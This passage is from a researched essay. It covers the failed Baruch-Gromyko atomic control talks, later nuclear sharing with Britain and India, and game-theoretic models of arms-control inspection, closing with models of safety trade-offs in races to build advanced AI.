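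| Gromyko | When the convention takes effect | Members renounce atomic weapons, which only the United States has | The United States has stopped making bombs in return for a promise |
| Gromyko | Within three months | The United States destroys its bombs | The United States has no bombs, and no inspector has entered the Soviet Union |
| Gromyko | Within six months | Each government makes violations a crime under its own law | Each member relies on the others to prosecute their own officials |
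| Gromyko | No date | Members exchange information and work out methods of control | The United States has explained its industrial methods before any control exists |

Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the Baruch sequence as containing a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process while losing little. The Soviet Union could not undo the disclosure once foreign surveyors had seen where its mines and factories were. Goldschmidt explains that the Soviet government relied on the secrecy of those locations for protection against an American atomic attack, so the survey would have revealed military targets as well as geological information.

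The American loss under Gromyko's plan would have been easier to reverse than it looks, because his ban covered weapons but not the plants that made the material for them. A country that kept its plants and engineers could build more bombs. The stockpile was also small, fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures. But rebuilding would have taken time, and the United States was rapidly demobilising its army and counted on those few bombs to offset the Soviet divisions in Europe. It would also have had no way to know whether Soviet engineers were building bombs in the meantime.

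Most of the Commission preferred the American plan. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in its favour on the day of Gromyko's reply, according to the Australian delegation to the United Nations. The British representative said that he approved of the penalties because the plan obviously involved risks.

### From the first vote to the Soviet test

Gromyko at first dismissed inspection. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private committee meeting in late July that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He also denied that his government wanted violators punished only by national governments. The Security Council could impose sanctions, he said, though the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there.

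By the autumn the Soviet position was shifting toward international control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), by the historian David Holloway, traces the change through cables from Stalin's personal archive. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who was advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the Soviet "passive defense" made the country appear to oppose any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November Molotov asked to add permanent control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals at the General Assembly, and Stalin agreed within two days.

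On 5 December Baruch submitted the conclusions that he wanted the Commission to adopt, and Gromyko sent the text to Moscow (Gromyko 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). Under these conclusions, the permanent members would have to agree not to use their veto to protect a violator. The Commission would supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete and the next could begin. The Agreed Declaration had not assigned such decisions to anyone, and Congress had assigned them only to itself. From the Soviet point of view the Commission was a poor choice, because ten of its twelve members supported the American plan.

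Baruch insisted on a vote before the end of the year, and on 30 December the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The *New York Herald Tribune*, in an account that appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, was far too optimistic in reporting that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement and that the members agreed on much else. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947, after Baruch had resigned.

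The 1946 Act had cut Britain off from American help, and in January 1947 the British cabinet secretly decided to make its own bomb. In February the victors wrote a ban on atomic weapons into their peace treaties with Italy, Finland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Goldschmidt takes these bans as proof that nobody still believed in a universal ban. He says even Oppenheimer, whose ideas had shaped the American plan, was by then among the officials who wanted to break off the talks.

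Then on 11 June 1947 Gromyko offered a proper inspection scheme. An International Control Commission, set up within the framework of the Security Council, would have its own inspectors with access to any facility for mining, producing or storing atomic materials. They could check accounts, weigh and analyse materials, and demand explanations. They would visit periodically and make special investigations when they suspected a violation. Nations would keep their own plants, and Gromyko refused continuous inspection, saying it would amount to "supervision and management".

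The next day Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He saw the offer as a trade in which the Americans would lift their secrecy about nuclear technology and the Russians would lift the iron curtain enough to let visitors into their mines and plants. The proposal went further in at least one respect than the inspections most countries later accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it covered uranium mines.

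But Gromyko still insisted that the ban on weapons be in force before governments concluded the convention that would create the inspectors. The Western delegates hardly discussed his plan and spent most of that year drafting the details of their own. After many sessions, they decided that the Authority should not own uranium still in the ground. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947) reported that in August Gromyko rejected the resulting proposals as a threat to national sovereignty.

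On 5 April 1948 the majority rejected the Soviet proposals by nine votes to two. Experts from Britain, Canada, China and France, including Goldschmidt for France, had drafted the reasons. They argued that periodic visits would not prevent diversion, that inspectors would have no effective way to find hidden plants, and that the proposals did not provide for prompt enforcement. They also objected that even this weak control would begin only after every bomb had been destroyed. They called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that nobody else could make them. Goldschmidt noted in 1986 that 127 states had since done so by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though none had a stockpile to give up.

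The Commission reported its deadlock in May 1948, but the dispute continued outside it. According to the United Nations record, a speaker on the Soviet side complained in the Security Council in June that the Commission had had almost two years to conclude at least a ban. In November, Moscow prepared instructions for its delegates on the majority's proposal to set quotas for each country's production of atomic material. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the instructions described the quotas as useless unless a ban on weapons came first.

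The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Its first reactor had started up at Christmas 1946, a few days before the Commission's vote. Soviet engineers therefore went from reactor to bomb in under three years, about as fast as the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe record that the test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The talks at the United Nations stopped in November, by which time the Americans no longer had a monopoly to bargain with.

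### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If they are right, removing any one cause might not have prevented it.

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, three months before the Agreed Declaration and ten months before Baruch's speech. That timing is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that better terms would have worked. Holloway warns that the attention Stalin and Molotov paid to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and for that they needed a respectable counter-proposal, whether or not they expected anyone to accept it. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

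Even this does not quite settle the matter. A government that has just watched a rival destroy two cities with a new weapon will start work on its own, whatever terms it might later accept for stopping. Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, and a plan that left those bombs until last gave him no reason to expect otherwise. The evidence is also thin. Gromyko was recalling events from decades before, and most of Holloway's cables come from the last three months of 1946 and concern tactics at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the relative lack of historical work on the Soviet side limits their own account.

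Espionage made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse Baruch's plan. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, and other agents passed American and British secrets to Moscow. According to a Wilson Center account of Soviet atomic espionage, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, drew up requests for information, and he and a few colleagues evaluated the material they received. Conditional sharing gives the holder leverage only if the recipient cannot get the technology some other way, and by 1946 Soviet scientists already had some of the knowledge that Baruch was withholding until the final stage. The consultants had admitted that they could not estimate how much the United States would lose by disclosure without knowing what a rival already knew, and the answer would have strengthened their case for disclosing early. Espionage does not fully explain the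 deadlock, however, because the Soviet government was also demanding the destruction of the American bombs, which spying could not achieve.

American officials were attached to their atomic monopoly. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Truman as refusing any agreement to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. *International Control*, a history by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), says that because its army was shrinking, the United States would not give up its deterrent against Soviet troops in Europe without adequate controls. Zaidi and Dafoe say that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. That judgement fits Baruch's conduct in December, when he forced a vote he knew the Soviet Union would not support,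 but by the same account the consultants sincerely believed in their plan.

The Soviet Union refused international ownership throughout, but its position on inspection changed. It was dismissive of inspection in July 1946, accepted it in principle that November, and offered a detailed version the following June. Nobody tested the offer, so nobody knows whether Soviet officials would have let inspectors in. Goldschmidt suspects that Moscow may have felt free to make the offer because its condition that weapons be banned first ensured that the West would refuse.

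The order of the steps gave each government a good reason to refuse, even if it sincerely wanted an agreement. Putting control first would have exposed Soviet territory to a country that still had the bomb, and putting disarmament first would have required the United States to scrap the bomb before it could see into Soviet territory. To that extent, the case supports the general claim that the other side's promise to follow is not enough when the first step requires a large sacrifice and is hard to reverse.

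The failure of these talks doesn't show that no order could have worked. Neither side's first plan proposed a gradual exchange, in which the United States would give up particular bombs in return for particular steps by the Soviet Union to open up, and either side could stop if the other did. American officials had considered looser arrangements, such as a State Department plan of December 1945 that Zaidi and Dafoe describe, which would have let the parties move to the next stage without completing the one before. Wu describes the Commission's treatment of the transition as inconclusive. The negotiators therefore rejected two extreme sequences without seriously trying anything in between. Stalin might well have rejected a gradual exchange too. The talks happened only once, with a Soviet leader who was already building a bomb, so nobody can separate the effect of the sequence from the effect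 of his intentions.

Goldschmidt, who had helped defeat the Soviet proposals of 1947, later wondered whether he had missed a unique chance. He did not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. But he thought that if the two sides had made enough progress on an inspection treaty by the time of the Soviet test, they might have agreed to keep small arsenals while all other countries had none. They would have had to drop the question of whether disarmament or inspection came first, and accept inspectors while they still had bombs.

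## 1949–1974: sharing resumes on promises and partial inspection

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American law still forbade the Atomic Energy Commission to tell the British how to build a plutonium plant, something the Soviets already knew. Over the next 25 years the United States gradually loosened the ban, and Canada and other countries began supplying reactors abroad, though nobody had set up the effective and enforceable safeguards that the leaders of 1945 had demanded.

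### Britain loses its access and regains it

The quarrel with Britain began over a short memorandum that Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King initialled in November 1945, the day after the Agreed Declaration. It called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy among their three countries. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs, recounts the argument that followed. In April 1946 Attlee cabled that the phrase had to mean at least a full exchange of information. The wartime partners had put the large plants in the United States, so the engineering knowledge had built up there, and Britain now needed it. Truman answered that nobody had told him the memorandum obliged his country to help build another atomic plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had.

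He also objected on principle. The three governments had just asked the United Nations to control atomic energy, and he did not want people to say that he had agreed to equip Britain the next morning. Attlee replied in June that wartime cooperation should continue until a wider system could replace it. Exempting allies would have made the public offer look like cover for arming an alliance, but refusing to do so shut out a partner that had helped create the technology.

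Canada avoided taking sides. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported that Attlee had pressed Mackenzie King to take a strong position and that King had declined. The Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had always given the Americans full information and that an American official was permanently stationed at Chalk River, Canada's atomic research site. The United States was therefore still receiving information from Canada while American officials debated whether they had to share any of their own.

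The 1946 Act ended the debate, and Britain built its own bomb with people who already knew much of the work. According to CCNR's *Canada's Plutonium Contribution*, which reprints parts of the British official history, John Cockcroft ran the Canadian project, where his team designed the NRX reactor at Chalk River, before he returned to Britain to direct the new research establishment at Harwell. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the weapons work. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

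A year earlier, Congress had passed *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the Commission give another country secret data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but nothing on designing or manufacturing weapons. The commissioners had to agree unanimously, and the President had to approve in writing after a recommendation from the National Security Council. In this law, "safeguards" now meant measures to keep the data secret. A recipient had to show that it had such measures, but did not have to promise peaceful use or admit an inspector.

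The larger change became law on 2 July 1958, according to *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958). It allowed the United States to share secret weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained that the ally needed its own laboratories, factories and test site, and that testing a few devices would not be enough. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement the next day. James Ramey recounts in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that military agreements of this kind had to wait sixty days, during which the two houses could veto them.

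Britain therefore regained its access by building bombs, without accepting any international safeguard. Other factors helped, notably the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which made Washington keener to pool research with its allies, but Congress made capability the legal test. That test was defensible, because a design that would save a beginner years adds less to the danger when the recipient already makes bombs, and two allies waste money by solving the same problems twice. But it also gave other allies that wanted American designs, as France did, a reason to build weapons first, which the 1946 Act had been supposed to discourage.

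### Atoms for Peace and the reversed order

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the governments with atomic programmes give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and use it for medicine, agriculture and electric power. Eisenhower made the offer without waiting for disarmament or a complete control system. His programme of peaceful assistance was named Atoms for Peace after the speech.

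American officials reasoned that refusing to share reactors would no longer do much to stop their spread, because Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union all had working reactors and could offer them on easy terms. A country that built its own reactor would also have no obligation to allow inspection, whereas the United States could ask for inspection in return for supplying one. In 1945 peaceful technology had been the reward for accepting safeguards, and officials now hoped that offering it would persuade countries to accept them.

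Henry Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls* argues that they could tolerate leaky inspection because they feared a knockout blow, a surprise attack large enough to defeat a great power. In January 1953 a panel of State Department consultants estimated that the Soviet Union might need anywhere from 600 to 15,000 bombs to destroy the American economy beyond recovery. Next to these numbers, the theft of enough material for a few bombs looked minor. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, accepted in 1957 that even under the best controls a government might secretly divert enough for "twenty, forty or even fifty" very large bombs, but he thought the weapons held by others would deter anyone from using those bombs.

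Stassen had specified how much failure he would accept. His tolerance made some sense between two powers with big arsenals, but very little in a region where nobody had a bomb and the first one would alarm every neighbour. Sokolski faults the programme for neglecting these small diversions and quotes the writer Leonard Beaton, who called it "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history". Beaton is too harsh, since the choice by then was often between an inspected reactor and an uninspected one. But that argument for supplying reactors works only if the supplier insists on inspection.

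Section 141 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the old condition for exchanging restricted data but made an exception for anything authorised by section 144. That section let the President share restricted data on reactors, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on industrial uses. This was most of what the Agreed Declaration had withheld, so the condition no longer mattered outside weapons.

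Each transfer needed an "agreement for cooperation" under section 123. The partner had to guarantee that it would protect the secrets, not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, and not pass material or data to anyone unauthorised. The President had to find in writing that the deal posed no unreasonable risk, and the Joint Committee had thirty days to examine it. The presidential finding replaced the vote of both houses that the 1946 Act had required. American negotiators often sought inspection rights as a matter of policy, but section 123 required only guarantees from the partner.

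Governments also released a good deal of knowledge without requiring any guarantee. Section 142 required the Commission to keep reviewing its secrets and to release whatever it could publish "without undue risk". The United States and other governments declassified a large body of work for the United Nations conference on peaceful uses, held in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. Scientists there presented papers on reactor design and on the chemistry of extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Sokolski identifies the conference as a source of plutonium know-how for other countries. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, was its president.

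### The inspection powers of the IAEA

Eisenhower's agency was founded in July 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article XII of its statute gave it powers that look strong on paper. It could examine the design of a plant, demand records and reports, approve the method of reprocessing spent fuel, and require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Its inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data". If they found a violation, the Agency's board could cut off help, ask for its materials back, and report the matter to the Security Council, where the permanent members still had their vetoes.

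These powers applied only to projects that the Agency itself assisted, or where governments asked it to step in. A country that obtained a reactor directly from another government could avoid them. The main suppliers also had no common procedure. In September 1958, more than a year after the Agency's founding, the United States, Britain and Canada were still exchanging papers on what kind of safeguards their nuclear exports needed (Canadian Mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1958). Meanwhile, they competed for influence. In their progress report for the year to June 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department told the White House that the United States still led other nations in assisting peaceful uses abroad.

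### CIRUS and the Indian test of 1974

Canada had already made its most consequential export. On 28 April 1956 it agreed to give India an NRX-type research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, India supplied the site and local labour and materials, while Canada paid for design, manufacture and supervision, and trained the staff. Canada contributed $9.5 million of a total of about $17 million, according to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical account of Canadian reactor sales.

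The United States supplied the heavy water for CIRUS, whose name stands for Canada-India-Reactor-United States (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Heavy water slows neutrons and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. This mattered later because India could make natural uranium fuel without buying enrichment from anyone.

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and gave the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. The 1956 agreement left the fuel supply to be settled before the reactor was ready to run. That gave Canada one more chance to ask for inspection, after it had already paid for most of the plant.

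It made poor use of that chance. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records the fuel terms that a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed American officials in confidence that April. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India would use any plutonium they produced only for peaceful purposes, keep its own records, inspect itself, and carry out its own physical audit once a year. Canada could request a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel, although, according to the same document, nobody could distinguish this from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor. India could offer Canada an equivalent quantity as a substitute, at a fair market price, or keep all the plutonium.

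The American official replied that he thought Canada had no safeguards. Williamson privately agreed that the terms were poor. He explained that Lorne Gray of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state reactor company, had negotiated the original deal with Bhabha before the foreign ministry knew of it. By the time safeguards came up, he said, Canada was so deeply involved in the project that it had to accept whatever terms it could get. Three days later he added that India would otherwise have finished the reactor alone, with Indian fuel and no Canadian advisers.

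This is the standard defence of a weak bargain, but Williamson's next remark undermines it. The Canadians feared that the reactor would fail without them and damage Canada's reputation. If so, India still needed Canadian help in 1960, and Canada had more leverage than it used, but it was unwilling to let its own showpiece fail. The American official worried that other recipients would ask for the same terms and that American manufacturers would press Washington to match them, and he doubted that the United States could hold firm on its own sales. One supplier's concession could therefore weaken every other supplier's position, which was presumably why both governments wanted to keep the letter quiet.

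Warning signs appeared years before the explosion. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), drawing on declassified documents, reports that Canadian inspectors visiting the reactor in June 1968 saw data that suggested work towards a nuclear device. Around 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes how the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The State Department gave a similar warning about American heavy water, arguing that a "peaceful" nuclear explosive was indistinguishable from a weapon. India maintained that an explosion for a purpose such as excavation was a peaceful use.

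India exploded its device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986) describes India as the first and, at that date, only country to set off a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes. The plutonium came from CIRUS fuel, which India reprocessed at its own plant in Trombay, near Bombay. Gray said publicly that none of the material could have come from the power station at Rajasthan, a later Canadian-assisted project. State Department records show that Canadian officials who had inspected the Indian sites privately told the American embassy they disagreed, conceding only that Gray's statement might be "technically correct" about the device itself. Rajasthan at least had outside inspection, under a safeguards agreement among the IAEA, Canada and India.

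Proper inspection of CIRUS would have made a hidden diversion harder. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an American embassy cable written on the day of the test, quotes a 1972 opinion from Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board that India could easily take enough plutonium for a first device and record it as scrap or processing losses. Inspection might also have given earlier notice of the test. American intelligence had put the odds of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even" in August 1972, but then paid the subject less attention, so the explosion took Washington by surprise.

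But India had been fairly open about its reading of the promise. Schneider reviewed Indian statements about peaceful explosives and wrote, "We find no dissimulation here." Even an exact count of the plutonium could not have settled whether a peaceful explosion broke the agreement, because India had never agreed to a definition with the suppliers. The suppliers had only announced their own, fourteen years after handing over the technology. They also had little left to take back: Canada cut off nuclear supplies after the test, but CIRUS remained the main source of plutonium for India's weapons into the 1980s, and the National Security Archive dates the reactor's closure to 2010.

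### Sharing the safeguard itself

In the early 1960s American officials considered helping the Soviet Union with a safeguard rather than with a technology that needed safeguards. The safeguard was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. His officials also wanted Moscow to know about them, since a Soviet bomb fired by accident or by a rogue officer could start a war as easily as an American one. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American precautions in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan.

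In this case, the United States had no reason to wait for verification. The Soviet government had its own interest in stopping its officers from firing without orders, and the United States would gain if the Soviets fitted the locks and lose little if they did not. But a detailed description might reveal how a weapon worked or how to defeat the lock, and a government less worried about accidents might deploy its weapons more freely.

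In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the success of such transfers depends on how complex the technology is. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could work out their own version from the general idea, without seeing an American weapon. More complex safety systems depend on tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by working together and cannot easily write down. Passing it on takes more than willing leaders. The two sides' experts need long contact and trust, and the work brings them close to weapon details that both governments guard. Even with the simple locks, American officials could not check whether the Soviet Union had installed them.

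## Since 1961: theories of when an unverified bargain holds

Unlike the offer of coded locks, most bargains over a dangerous technology reward cheaters, at least until they are caught. In the 1960s, economists and mathematicians began to calculate how likely detection must be for a bargain to hold, and to look for other ways to sustain one when detection is unlikely.

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961, and Schelling (1980) still referred readers to it. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive, or cheaper to prepare for. Stimson had wanted to make Russia trustworthy by trusting it. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that enemies could cooperate out of self-interest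 without trusting each other, and that pretending to trust each other might stop them from seeing where that interest lay.

### How likely detection has to be

An inspection game is a mathematical model with two players, an inspector and an inspectee who may break the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the goal as a scheme that ideally induces the inspectee to obey. The field grew out of the arms control problems of the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

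Take a country that gets 3 if it keeps an agreement, 5 if it cheats and nobody finds out, and 1 if it cheats and inspectors catch it. If they catch a cheat with probability $p$, cheating is worth $5(1-p)+p$ on average, so the country keeps the agreement if

$5-4p\le 3$

That requires $p$ to be at least 0.5. If the prize for undetected cheating rises to 20 because the technology is more decisive, the condition becomes $20-19p\le 3$, and $p$ must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. As the prize grows further, the required probability of detection approaches 1, but no inspectorate can detect cheating with certainty.

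The penalty matters as much as the prize. With the original prize of 5, lowering a caught cheat's payoff from 1 to −5 reduces the required probability of detection to 0.2. If he still ends up with 3, he loses nothing by getting caught and only certain detection will deter him, which is close to the case that worried Iklé.

An inspector can have a 0.5 probability of catching a violation without watching all the time. Suppose she can make only one visit in two months, and a plant manager needs one unwatched month to cheat. If she chooses the month by tossing a coin, he has an even chance of being caught whichever month he picks. If she always came in the first month, he could wait and cheat in the second. One visit in three months would give her only a one-in-three chance of catching him, which is too low.

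The inspector also does better to announce the odds of an inspection, though not the dates. If she makes no commitment and expects the manager to be honest, she will be tempted to skip the inspection, and he knows it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that when the inspector announces her procedures in advance, the inspectee will, under reasonable assumptions, obey the rules. Wittman (2014), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, showed that, paradoxically, the better the verification technology, the less often anyone will use it. In the game above, an inspection that catches cheating 60 per cent of the time has to take place on five occasions out of six, but a perfect one on only half of them.

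All this assumes that the inspector knows how much the other side would gain by cheating. A government with a secret plan for the technology has an incentive to let her underestimate that gain.

### How soon detection has to come

The single-round game leaves out time. Suppose the two sides deal with each other indefinitely and value each period at 0.9 of the one before it (economists call this number the discount factor). A cheat who escapes notice for $k$ periods collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards, while an honest country collects 3 throughout. Adding up the two streams gives a condition of the same shape as before:

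$5-4\times 0.9^k\le 3$

So $0.9^k$ has to be at least 0.5. It is 0.53 for six periods and 0.48 for seven, so the inspectors have six periods to find the cheating. With a prize of 20, the threshold is again 0.89, and they have to find it within one period. A less patient government is also harder to deter. With a discount factor of 0.8 and the original prize, the inspectors have three periods.

The calculation assumes that nobody knows which period will be the last and that the injured side can still impose the penalty when it discovers the cheating. The second assumption fails if cheating gives one side a decisive advantage. If secret work produces a usable bomb in the fourth period, finding it in the sixth may be useless, however patient everyone is. The IAEA's estimates of how quickly a state could make bomb parts give inspectors a deadline for detecting such work.

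### When the alarm is wrong

Inspectors also accuse honest countries. Suppose that 10 countries in 100 cheat, and that inspectors raise an alarm for 90 per cent of the cheats and 10 per cent of the honest countries. They will then accuse nine cheats and nine honest countries, so half of their accusations will be wrong.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied the standard rule of probability for such cases to arms control. If $c$ is the chance of cheating that an analyst assumed beforehand, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the rate of false alarms, then the chance that an alarm is right is

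$\frac{dc}{dc+f(1-c)}$

Reasonable people can therefore disagree about the same alarm. With the rates above, an analyst who had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent would raise it to about 8 per cent, and one who had put it at 50 per cent would raise it to 90. O'Neill thought American officials had been measuring the wrong thing. In 1979 the Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, described a rating system in which a detection rate of 90 per cent or more counted as "high confidence", with no mention of false alarms, so a monitoring system that accused everybody would have qualified.

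O'Neill's main result is that a better verification system can leave more ambiguity, because it deters cheating and so makes any particular alarm less believable. The Reagan administration had wanted verification that left little ambiguity. To use invented figures, suppose 30 per cent of countries would cheat under the system above, in which case an alarm is right 79 per cent of the time. A better system detects 95 per cent of cheats, accuses only 5 per cent of honest countries, and deters all but 5 per cent of countries from cheating. An alarm is then right only half the time, even though far fewer countries cheat.

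False alarms also reduce the benefit of honesty. If inspectors wrongly punish an honest country 10 per cent of the time, the value of keeping the agreement falls from 3 to 2.8, and the detection probability needed in the first game rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The effect is small in a single round but accumulates in repeated play. If one alarm ends the agreement permanently, two honest sides have only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten inspections.

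*Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both players want to avoid false alarms, so they share a reason to check again before anyone retaliates. If 10 per cent cheat, an alarm from a second, independent inspection raises the chance of a real violation from 50 to 90 per cent. But second inspections take time, and there may not be enough if a country is close to a bomb.

### What inspectors see besides violations

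In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse inspections because inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Many theorists had blamed the absence of arms control on the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a country can usually make its compliance visible by letting the other side look.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The first state keeps a deal if

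$\delta[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]S\ge \delta\lambda G-k$

Here $\delta$ is the discount factor, $\lambda$ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, $\tau$ is the chance that the watcher spots work that has not yet succeeded, and $k$ is what the work costs. $G$ is how much better off the state would be if the work succeeded than if the deal collapsed. $S$ is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

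The share of attempts the watcher needs to spot depends heavily on how fast the secret work can succeed. Suppose $\delta = 0.9$, $S = 3$, $G = 5$ and $k = 0.1$. If a period's work has a 10 per cent chance of success, the watcher needs to spot about 3 per cent of attempts, but this rises to about 59 per cent if the chance of success is 50 per cent.

That gives a minimum for openness, and Coe and Vaynman add a maximum. The more a state opens up, the more the inspecting state learns about where to aim, whom to recruit and which defences are weak, and at some point it gains more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. If the maximum is below the minimum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. A related risk is that an inspector could steal valuable technology from a plant or laboratory.

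They show that without this trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The watcher would see any cheating at once and could respond just as well as it could have without a deal, so both sides would save the cost of an arms race and lose nothing.

Their clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. On Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the Americans would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so suspicion of Iraq had some basis. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure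 that Germany remained inferior. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the construction of the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. The Soviet Union's fear in 1946 that surveyors would locate its factories for American bombers fits the same pattern.

The trade-off is worse for some activities than for others. A ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium requires inspecting a few large plants. If the ban covered only turning the material into weapons, inspectors might have to search many military bases for small-scale work that looks like tests of ordinary explosives. The trade-off is also worse in a closed state where the army runs the plants than in a state with a free press and civilian owners.

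Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Their model also simplifies by assuming that the watcher can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, that inspection costs nothing, and that everyone learns at once when secret work succeeds. Only one side can arm in the main version, though they get the same main results in an appendix where both sides can.

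### Races among several developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race in which each developer can get ahead by being less careful. Each of $n$ teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams' enmity, $e$, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

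If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. The table shows the results of this formula, and of two longer ones for better-informed teams, when $\mu$ is 1.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
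| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More rivals and more hostility raise the risk here, but so, surprisingly, does more information. This weakens the case for using inspection to calm a race, since inspectors are likely to reveal how far each side has got.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. A company that discloses its progress might therefore reassure a distant follower but alarm a close one. The paper also found that under most conditions a race is at least as dangerous, and often more dangerous, when a small lead gives a larger chance of winning.

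These results depend on severe simplifications. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each step up in safety lowers a team's competitive score by the same amount, full safety removes all risk, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The teams also cannot make agreements. The percentages therefore apply only to races without a bargain, so we can't use them to judge whether one would survive.

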